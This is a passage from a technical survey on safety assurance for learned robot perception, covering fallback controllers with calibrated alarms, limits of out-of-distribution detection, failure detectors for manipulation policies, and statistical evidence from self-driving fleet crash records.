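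Suppose braking takes 20 metres. If the heading estimate is wrong by 7 degrees, the aircraft drifts about 2.4 metres sideways as it brakes, and it may already be 1.3 metres further out than estimated. To stay within 6 metres of the centreline, the controller must therefore keep the estimated position within about 2.3 metres of it when the estimated heading is straight ahead. Doubling the tolerated errors would raise the allowance for them to 7.4 metres, which is more than the 6 available, so no plan would be safe. Tolerating only smaller errors gives the aircraft more room, but more errors then count as faults and the aircraft stops more often.

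Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft is safe for the whole run if a safe plan exists at the start and the alarm goes off no later than the first perception fault. Until the alarm, every estimate is within the tolerated error, so each fallback plan is valid. After it, the controller stops using the estimates, so the remaining risk is a late alarm.

### Calibrating the alarm on first faults

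The alarm uses an anomaly score from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Sinha and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the same clear-morning images as the position network. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, and the score is the size of its error. The guarantee holds even if the score is a poor indicator of faults. But if the score were pure noise, the calibration would set the threshold so low that the aircraft would stop almost immediately on most runs.

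To set the threshold, engineers need trial runs in which they know the aircraft's true position. In each run that has a perception fault, they record the score at the first fault. Each run contributes only one score and the runs are independent, so the conformal rank argument applies. With 20 recorded scores, the chance that a new first fault scores below all of them is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An alarm that goes off whenever the score reaches the lowest recorded value misses at most that share of first faults.

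For a chosen error rate δ, the general result is

Prob(safe throughout the run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

Here |A| is the number of recorded faults, not the number of runs. TV is the total variation distance between first faults in the trials and first faults after deployment, with each fault described by the true state, the estimate and the score at that moment. To keep the total risk at 5% when TV is zero, engineers must set δ to 0.05 − 1/(|A| + 1). With 19 or fewer faults, δ would be zero or negative, so the alarm would have to go off whatever the score. With 100 faults, the threshold can rise to the fifth-lowest score, which reduces false alarms.

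TV is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the engineers collect the trial runs using Fallback-Safe MPC with a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers the fallback at the first fault. This setup also keeps the aircraft safe during the trials, even in bad weather. Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound TV tightly without such conditions. If snow never occurred in the trials but causes a tenth of first faults after deployment, TV can be as high as 0.1, and a 90% guarantee falls to 80%. If all the faults are of a new kind, there may be no guarantee left.

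### The runway test

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator, using the same network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. They drew the weather for each run at random, calibrated the alarm on 100 runs, and tested it on 900 new ones.

The share of faults that the alarm missed stayed within the theoretical bound at every risk level Sinha and colleagues tried. There were almost no false alarms at risk levels as low as 5%. With the risk set to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. The team also simulated the stopped runs without the fallback, and over 80% of them ended in failure. The rest show that a perception fault does not always cause an accident, so some of the stops were unnecessary.

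These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation in which the assumptions were true by design. The test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, and the simulator supplied the exact position and speed. Under these conditions, the method worked as the theorem implies, which shows that a simple anomaly score can be good enough to avoid constant false alarms. The simulation did not measure how often a real airport would violate the assumptions.

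Comparing 100 runs with 40,000 images also somewhat understates the work a trial takes, because each run contains many images and engineers have to know the aircraft's true position throughout. Even so, a short trial at a new airport is much more practical than retraining the network there. Sinha and colleagues suggest, for example, that engineers could run such a trial before an aircraft trained on American runways is deployed in Europe. An ordinary test with the same 100 runs would only have measured how often the aircraft left the runway, whereas the calibrated alarm also prevents most of those failures.

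### What still has to be true

Fallback-Safe MPC assumes nothing about the network's accuracy in new weather. Its assumptions are easier to state, and most concern simpler parts of the system.

| Assumption | For the aircraft | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The motion model is right and disturbances are bounded | Wind and slipping tyres change its path by no more than a known amount | Ice makes the braking distance much longer |
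| The basic sensors are accurate | The wheel encoders always give the true speed | The wheels lock, and the encoders read zero while the aircraft slides |
| A safe state is within reach and stays safe | The aircraft can stop on the runway and remain there | Another aircraft is about to land |
| The engineers have recorded enough faults | At least 20 trial runs contain a perception fault, for a 5% risk | Faults are too rare to collect |
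| The mix of environments stays the same | Faults after deployment resemble those in the trials | The first snow falls after the trials end |

Engineers can support the first two assumptions well by measuring braking on wet and icy surfaces and installing several independent speed sensors. But one cause can break several assumptions at once. Freezing rain could obscure the camera's view, lengthen the braking distance and make the wheels lock, so the fallback may be least reliable when the aircraft has to use it.

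Recorded faults are hard to collect from a good system. If a network has a perception fault in one run in 1,000, engineers can expect to need about 20,000 runs to collect 20 faults. With faults this rare, the overall risk is low even without an alarm, because a run can become unsafe only if a fault occurs, but the bound does not account for this. Engineers could create faults on purpose, for instance by running trials only in heavy rain, but the trials would then no longer have the same mix of environments as normal operation, and TV might not be zero.

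The last assumption is a form of exchangeability, but it is weaker than the one needed for the network itself. The deployment weather may be completely different from the training weather, as long as it resembles the weather in the trials. The guarantee does not cover conditions that were absent from both the training and the trials. The alarm may well go off in such conditions, because the images are unfamiliar, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The next section discusses whether alarms generally work in such cases.

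### Robots that cannot simply stop

Stopping is a safe fallback for a taxiing aircraft or a warehouse cart, but not for a flying drone, a lander above the Moon or a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Critics can reasonably say that the approach moves the difficulty from the network to the fallback, and that many robots have no known fallback that is always safe. Sinha and colleagues agree that engineers often take such a fallback for granted. They mainly respond by choosing a recovery set that suits the robot and restricting normal operation so that the robot can always reach it.

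They illustrate this with two simulated drones whose cameras fail. Both can still measure their orientation and speed, and have a perfect alarm. The first is landing, and its recovery set consists of states from which it can fly up into open space. It plans its descent so that it can always abort in time, and when the camera fails, it climbs away. A drone with a similar controller but no fallback plan crashes. Climbing is only a temporary solution, because the theorem covers a run of limited length, and a real drone has a limited battery and may share the sky with others.

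The second drone has to cross a busy road. It can land on either side but not on the road, so it has two separate recovery sets. It approaches while staying able to land on the near side, slows down, and crosses only once it has found a plan that reaches the far side without the camera. A comparison drone flies normally and looks for a landing place only after its camera has failed, which is too late to avoid coming down on the road.

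Restricting normal operation in this way makes the second drone cross more slowly. On a wider road, or in stronger wind, no plan might keep a safe landing always within reach, and the drone would have to stay on its side of the road. That may be the right decision, but a delivery company would have to accept that it can't serve some customers.

Other designers use a fallback that keeps the robot going with less capable equipment. The Boeing 777's secondary controller flies the aircraft with older control laws that engineers understand well. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on a project that John Schierman led for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, traces how designs developed from a single backup controller to several recovery actions. An aircraft could then use one response for a fault in its guidance software and another for a fault in its flight control. Each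 additional response needs its own recovery region, and the system has to choose the right response.

Seshia's method requires early warning because the car hands control to its driver. It therefore replaces an assumption about the network with an assumption that the driver can take over within the warning time. For systems without a precise model, such as chemical plants, Foo reports that engineers may have to map the recovery region by experiment. Even then, they can't be sure that conditions will stay the same.

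Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer for when the fallback's assumptions fail. While the environment matches the model used in the safety proof, a monitor permits only actions that the proof allows. Once the environment departs from that model, the proof no longer applies, and the learned policy may try other actions. Fulton and Platzer train the policy to return to states that the model covers, which makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

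A car on a motorway remains a difficult case for all these designs. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to detect where the shoulder is and whether the lanes in between are free, which it can't do reliably when its perception fails. It could follow a plan based on its last reliable sensor data, but other cars keep moving, so that data is out of date within a few seconds. A second, independent set of sensors could guide the car to the shoulder, but engineers would then have to show that fog or heavy rain does not disable both sets at once.

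Robots that work for long periods have another problem if they cannot resume normal operation after an alarm. Fallback-Safe MPC cannot switch back to the camera, so a brief reflection on the lens can end the run. An aircraft on the ground can wait for someone to inspect it, but a drone that lands in a field after every false alarm needs someone to collect it, so its operator will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold.

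## Can a robot tell when its assumptions have failed?

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time, and the taxiing aircraft's alarm came with no guarantee for entirely new conditions. In such conditions, an alarm can detect a failed assumption only if the failure shows up in the robot's data before it causes harm, and some failures don't show up at all. If the icy-path robot records only temperature, no alarm can distinguish the humid region from the dry one. A rotated command frame is easier to detect because the arm no longer moves where the policy sends it. An alarm that compares commands with movements can detect this, but one that uses only single images will miss it.

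The trace also has to appear early enough. A cart that drives at 4 m/s and needs 4 metres to stop must get the alarm at least 4 metres before the obstacle. If the detector needs half a second of data to raise the alarm, the trace must appear at least 6 metres before the obstacle.

### The main alarm signals

Most detectors compute a score at every moment and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. One common score is the input's distance from the training data. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and engineers record the average and spread of each feature over the training images. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away. Snow may push many features that far out, but the score doesn't reflect changes that the features don't capture.

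The taxiing aircraft used reconstruction error, which is high when an autoencoder fails to reproduce an image. But the error can be low for an unfamiliar image that is easy to reproduce, such as a uniformly grey one. Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their estimates differ. The estimates from five runway networks might differ by at most 10 centimetres on a clear morning and by 3 metres in rain. But the networks were all trained on the same images, so they may all give the same wrong answer.

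Engineers can also compare sensors. If the camera's estimates imply that the aircraft has moved 5 metres and the wheel encoders give 3, at least one of them is wrong. This works only for quantities that the robot measures in two ways. Finally, engineers can train a second network on recordings of successful and failed runs to predict whether the current run will fail. This prediction is the closest to what the operator wants to know, but the second network is also learned and may fail in new conditions too.

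The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that established methods exist only for the first two. An image can look normal and produce a confident estimate even though the features the network usually relies on are missing. The paper proposes discarding the estimate in such cases.

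### Why most alarms can be false

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms (faults that trigger no alarm) but increases false alarms (alarms when nothing is wrong).

Suppose a fault occurs in one run in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 99 of the 100 faults. It would also give false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 normal runs. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

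Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1% per run is already hard, because a one-minute run at ten images a second has 600 chances for a false alarm. If these are independent, the rate per image has to be below about 0.0017%. Whether 11 alarms for each fault caught are acceptable depends on the consequences of a stop.

### What no detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. In their setting, an unfamiliar input belongs to a class absent from training, such as a dog in front of a warehouse robot that has learned only boxes and pallets. After deployment, an unknown share of the inputs is unfamiliar. The problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow. The same rate of convergence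 must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If pictures of known and unknown objects can follow any pair of distributions, detecting unknown objects is not learnable for any class of rules that offers a real choice, because the two kinds of picture can overlap. Suppose 20% of the pictures of known objects and 20% of the pictures of unknown ones are so dark that a box and a dog look the same. If 10% of new pictures show unknown objects, the best rule accepts the dark pictures as known and is wrong 2% of the time, while a rule that rejects them is wrong 18% of the time. If 90% show unknown objects, the error rates are reversed and the best rule rejects the dark pictures. The training data contain only known objects, so they are identical in both cases, and collecting more would not help a detector choose between the two rules.

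*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a definition in which the learner knows the share of unfamiliar inputs in advance. Detection can then be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. But an engineer who knows that share already knows a good deal about the robot's new surroundings.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable for many classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that ordinary learning works. Garov and Chaudhuri extend this result to the case where the rules are unrestricted, and to learners that may collect as much data as each situation requires.

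A robot cannot reliably tell from its training data alone whether a new load is familiar. For example, a robot that weighs its loads may have trained on 10,000 loads between 5 and 15 kg. Every weight in this range may be familiar, or the familiar loads may have only a trillion particular weights, with the unfamiliar loads in between. The training data would almost certainly look the same in both cases. A detector that accepts new weights between the training loads will accept every unfamiliar load in the second case, while one that rejects them will reject almost every familiar load in the first. No real warehouse resembles the second case, but a guarantee without further assumptions has to cover it.

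Detection becomes learnable again under extra conditions. All the conditions in the table also assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

| Added condition | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs keep a minimum distance from all familiar ones, and the familiar region has a limited size | Yes |
| The probability density of the familiar inputs, or of the unfamiliar ones, changes smoothly, and the familiar region has a limited size | Yes |
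| The number of possible inputs is finite, and the neural network is large enough | Yes |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not if there are two or more measurements |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a continuous distribution | Yes, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every case |

Under the first condition, for example, every unfamiliar load might differ from all familiar ones by more than 0.1 kg. The robot can then accept any load within 0.1 kg of a training load without ever accepting an unfamiliar one. If the range from 5 to 15 kg is divided into 100 slots of 0.1 kg, the robot accepts every familiar load whose slot already contains a training load. After 3,700 training loads, on average at most about 1% of new familiar loads fall in an empty slot and might be rejected. With ten such measurements instead of one, there are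 10²⁰ slots, and the same formula gives 3.7 × 10²¹ examples for the same 1% limit.

The number of possible digital images is finite, so the third condition technically holds for cameras, but there are far too many images for this to help. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a separation seems likely for a dog among boxes, but less likely for a wet floor that looks almost like a dry one.

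The limits do not depend on how researchers score the detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, find similar limits when they use AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms. An engineer who installs a detector must therefore assume something about the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

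### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful inputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might not be a good safety monitor. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject the inputs on which the model is wrong, whether or not they resemble the training data. They call these inputs out-of-model-scope.

One example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% when their brightness is doubled. Suppose a robot receives equal numbers of both, and a perfect detector rejects every brightened image and accepts every original. About four in five rejections are unnecessary, because the network would have classified those images correctly. The detector also accepts the 6.3% of original images that the network gets wrong, which account for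 about a quarter of the network's errors across both sets.

Guérin and colleagues simulated detectors that perfectly identify unfamiliar images. They tested them in 54 scenarios, which combined two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some images belonged to new classes, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and others contained small changes designed to fool the network. For new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, and it missed more for the other kinds of change. The team also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking at spotting unfamiliar inputs differed from their ranking at spotting the network's errors. A developer who chooses a detector by its score on the usual benchmarks, which measure how well it spots unfamiliar inputs, may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

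These were image classifiers, not robots, and the proportion of missed errors depends on the test's mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The distinction still matters for robots. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a car that reads traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers set up its training. A check on whether the car is still in Europe would find only the first problem.

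The better a model handles new conditions, the less reliably an unfamiliar input signals an error. A robot trained in hundreds of homes may work well in most new kitchens, so an alarm that goes off in every new kitchen would mostly interrupt good work. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes FIDeL, a detector that addresses this problem in two stages. A conformal threshold first flags anomalies, and a vision-language model then discards those it classifies as harmless to the task. This should reduce false alarms, but the detector will miss any real failure that the vision-language model misclassifies as harmless.

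### Measuring performance instead of inputs

Engineers can avoid the question of what counts as unfamiliar by monitoring results. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a policy's expected cost in environments like those used for training. If the robot does much worse than the bound allows, its environments have probably changed in a way that affects the task. Let C be the upper bound and n the number of runs in the new conditions. The detector raises an alarm if

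average cost in the new runs − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > C

The square root allows for bad luck in the new runs, and δ′ is the probability that this allowance is too small. The bound C is wrong with probability at most δ, so the false-alarm rate is at most δ + δ′. This limit was 5% in most tests.

In one test, a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%, had to pick up bowls instead. The alarm goes off when the observed failure rate minus an allowance exceeds 0.10. With δ′ = 0.04, the allowance for three attempts is 0.73, so if all three fail, the result is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and the alarm goes off. The allowance for a single attempt is 1.27, so one failure can't trigger it. The alarm went off after three bowls on the real arm and four in simulation. When the team instead spread the mugs over a larger area, the alarm went off at a range of 50 centimetres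 on the real arm and 40 in simulation.

Farid and colleagues used a simulated drone to test whether the performance-based detector ignores harmless changes. They rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average performance. Two standard detectors that rely on the network's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of these cases as out-of-distribution, while the performance-based detector flagged 0.1%.

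In tests on the real drone, a fan created wind, which the policy's depth images do not show, so a detector that uses only those images or the policy's outputs could not have detected it directly. The performance-based detector went off only at the fan's full setting, about 5 m/s. It did not go off when the gaps between obstacles were narrower than in training. With ten flights per setting, the detector goes off only if the average cost exceeds the bound by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the drone can perform considerably worse without triggering an alarm. With 100 flights, an excess of 0.13 would be enough.

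The detector can also declare that conditions are no worse than in training, and engineers can limit the probability that this is false. But the detector may instead answer "unknown", and this guarantee against missed alarms does not cover faults that get that answer. An operator who needs protection from those faults would have to treat "unknown" as a reason to stop, which brings back many of the false alarms.

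The more basic drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before the alarm can go off. That is acceptable for an arm that drops bowls in a test area. The drone's cost rose as the drone got closer to obstacles, so near misses could trigger the alarm before a crash. But if an aircraft leaves the runway in its first snowfall, that one bad result comes too late to be useful. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, but the predictions would have to be reliable in the new conditions.

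### Detectors for general robot policies

Recent detectors for learned manipulation policies are designed to recognise a failing run while there is still time to intervene. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. A detector can compare the end of the old plan with the start of the new one, since both cover the same moments. A large difference suggests that the policy's choice of action is uncertain. This comparison requires no examples of failure, but it would miss a policy that reaches steadily for the wrong cup, because the successive plans agree.

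*Rewind-IL* (2026) uses this signal and sets its threshold from successful runs alone. After an alarm, the robot returns to an earlier saved state and tries again. In simulation and in tests with two-armed robots, this substantially raised the success rate, both for ordinary failures and when someone deliberately disturbed the robot. This fallback is useful as long as the robot can undo what it has done, which it can't if it has broken a cup, for example.

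A threshold set from successful runs limits only false alarms. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of them. By the rank argument, a new successful run of the same kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. Even a score of pure noise would meet this 5% limit while missing about 95% of failures. The alarm on the taxiing aircraft used recorded faults instead, so its guarantee covered missed alarms.

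*FailureSpot* (2026) tests whether a detector works on new tasks. It uses ten long manipulation tasks with 50 recorded runs each. It trains the detector on data from three tasks and uses all 350 runs of the other seven only for evaluation. The threshold comes from successful runs of the three training tasks, so the 1 in 20 argument no longer applies to the other seven, where normal scores may be higher. The evaluation grades the detector at every time step and compares when its alarm went off with when the failure began. This is much more informative than a single grade per run, which could give full credit to an alarm that went off after the cup hit the floor.

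*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals and raises an alarm if either passes its threshold. On six real tasks, including stacking blocks and a long sequence of kitchen steps, each signal worked well on some tasks, but only the combination worked well on nearly all of them. Combining signals can also increase false alarms, since two signals that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can together reach 10%. The three rival methods sampled 32 action sequences at a time and were too slow to run on a moving robot, so the researchers tested them on recordings. The paper's main comparison on the real tasks does not depend on any particular threshold. This is a fair way to rank detectors, but an operator also needs to know how often a given threshold would stop the robot unnecessarily.

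After an alarm, a robot with several fallbacks must identify the type of failure to choose between them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) measured how often a detector identified the right type at its first alarm. On a real robot with five types of failure, accuracy was 54% to 57% on tasks from its training, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data. On new tasks, it was 13% to 22%, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the other tests, which had seven types, accuracy on new tasks was 19% to 26%, compared with 14% for guessing. A detector may be more reliable at detecting failures than at classifying them, but these results give little reason to trust a robot to choose among specialised fallbacks in an unfamiliar task.

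### Which views gain, and what would settle the matter

Monitoring helps most when an assumption concerns something the robot can measure directly. It helps the approach that bounds change, for example, because a car can compare its actual braking with the minimum in its safety proof, provided it can do so before an emergency. It helps the fallback approach when faults develop slowly and stopping does little harm. Abstention methods that use unlabelled data from the new site avoid part of the limit that Fang and colleagues proved, because they do not have to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs using only familiar ones. Monitoring helps least when engineers hope that learned relations will carry over, because inputs can look entirely normal after such a relation has changed, and then only bad results reveal the change.

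Supporters of learned alarms can fairly argue that the impossibility theorems cover contrived environments, and that an imperfect alarm is usually better than none. The dispute is about how much engineers may rely on alarms in conditions not used to calibrate them. A convincing test would fix the policy, detector and threshold in advance and let outsiders choose the sites. After each alarm, the run would continue under a supervisor who prevents damage, so that testers could learn whether the alarm was necessary. They would report missed alarms, false alarms per hour, and the time between each alarm and the last moment when the fallback could still have worked.

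Such a test requires many failures. The detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of failures. If the policy fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 59 failures would take about 59,000 runs, so testers would probably have to cause some themselves.

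## How much can testing replace an assumption?

The figure of 59 caught failures comes from a calculation that applies to any unbroken run of successes. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

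p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Applying it doesn't require equations of motion or a theory of what a network has learned, so a long record of safe operation can look like a substitute for a proof.

Laboratory tests usually include few trials. A robot that succeeds in 50 trials out of 50 may still fail up to 6% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 78% to 97%. Narrowing that interval to two percentage points on either side of 90% takes about 860 trials. If two robot foundation models score 90% and 80% over 50 trials each, the second may be just as good as the first, because equally good models would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time.

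### Hundreds of millions of miles

American roads see somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles. If it had one fatal crash, it would need about 470 million miles.

The classic statement of this problem is *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The larger figures apply when the car has fatal crashes and is only slightly safer than human drivers. Given a human fatality rate of one per 100 million miles, a car that is 20% safer would have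 to drive about 14 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer at 95% confidence, and a car that is 5% safer would have to drive about 240 billion. They estimated that the fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

One reply was to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list about system safety, Bishop (2016) pointed out that seat belts and airbags will keep many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and 100 cars could drive that far in a year. Counting crashes instead of deaths assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier, on average, than those of human drivers.

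### The record of one fleet

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has the longest published driverless record. Its September figures (Waymo, 2026) cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are derived from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the same exact Poisson method Waymo uses.

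| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human drivers' crashes from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Its cars were involved in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The figures are 7 and 93 for crashes with pedestrians, and 88 and 169 for rear-end crashes. These counts include crashes that someone else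 caused.

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that airbag crashes, which don't depend on passengers, show a similar reduction. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points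 to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found about 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with cars built between 2018 and 2021.

Waymo did the main analysis itself, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has made an independent check. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers. Companies must report even slight contact, so the researchers counted only the Waymo crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. These were 22% of 736, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with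 4.06 for human drivers, as Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Two analyses with different methods have therefore found that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets, but neither establishes much about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has covered, and a fleet that was no safer would still have none about 7% of the time. Even a perfect record would fall just short of 95% confidence. Bishop's shortcut gives some encouragement. About 6% of the expected human injury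 crashes are serious or fatal, compared with fewer than 2% of Waymo's, so Waymo's crashes seem to be milder on average. This may not hold for other companies, whose cars might crash rarely but at high speed.

Other fleets have much shorter records. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October 2026 without an injury crash, according to a company report summarised in *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused nine injuries over that distance. By the rule of three, the robotaxis' injury-crash rate is at most about one per million miles. That limit is well below Waymo's figure for human drivers. It does not show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's, because Waymo's cars would also drive that distance without an injury crash about one time in eight.

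### Future miles and past miles

Thomas (2016) corrected Bishop's million-mile figure on the same mailing list, pointing out that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human fleet. Every figure in this section depends on a condition like this. The rule of three assumes that p is the same in every trial, including future ones, which is the exchangeability assumption again. When failures are rare, a small change in the mix of conditions can greatly change their rate. If 1% of future miles are on snow, and fatal crashes are 100 times as frequent there, the overall rate roughly doubles.

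Waymo's record excludes freeways and contains almost no evidence about snow, since its five cities have no significant snowfall. The company plans to start in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its record gives some reason for optimism about ordinary city streets, because its injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, while the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. But five cities are a small sample, and companies do not choose cities at random.

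A new city also starts with hardly any evidence. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that when the company first included the city, in June 2026, it had had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. That is a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time. Evidence on crashes that cause any injury accumulates much faster. Waymo had had about 5 of these in Atlanta by then, compared with 35 expected for human drivers, and that difference is hard to explain by luck.

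Waymo's software also changes, and the company pools the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. If each version were judged only on its own miles, and each drove 17 million (about a month's distance at the current pace), a version with no serious crashes would have a proved rate of at most 0.18 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an update that began in mid-September changed how the cars respond to police hand signals. The cars therefore now run different software from the cars in the record. Discarding 271 million miles because of one such change would be unreasonable, but keeping them relies on an engineering judgement that the update changed nothing else, which is hard to verify for a neural network whose weights have changed.

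### Rare hazards and where to look for them

A record also contains less information about hazards that are each rare. Two imaginary fleets might each have one dangerous event per million miles, with engineers who fix every kind of hazard they encounter. In the first fleet, ten kinds of hazard each occur once per 10 million miles. In the second, a thousand kinds each occur once per billion miles. After 271 million miles, the first fleet's engineers have almost certainly met and fixed all ten. The second fleet's engineers have met only about 240 of the thousand, so its rate of dangerous events has fallen by less than a quarter. Engineers can tell which fleet theirs resembles by counting the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If most recorded events are the only one of their kind, the next event will probably be of a new kind.

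Severity can also have a heavy tail. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a failure happens, but not on how much harm it does. Waymo's fleet has about 4,000 cars, and a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. If one update in 50 had such a fault, a company could easily release 20 without seeing it. The formula also assumes that events are independent, and crashes caused by the same update would not be.

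Simulation lets engineers concentrate on rare situations. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once every 100,000 miles. If the software avoids the child in all of 3,000 simulated encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.1% of such encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one such collision per 100 million miles, a result that would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving to establish. But the simulated result holds only if engineers know how often children run out and the simulator is accurate to within a fraction of 0.1%. Checking that accuracy against real encounters would take about 3,000 of them, or 300 million miles of driving, unless engineers can use dummies on a test track or well-established physics instead.

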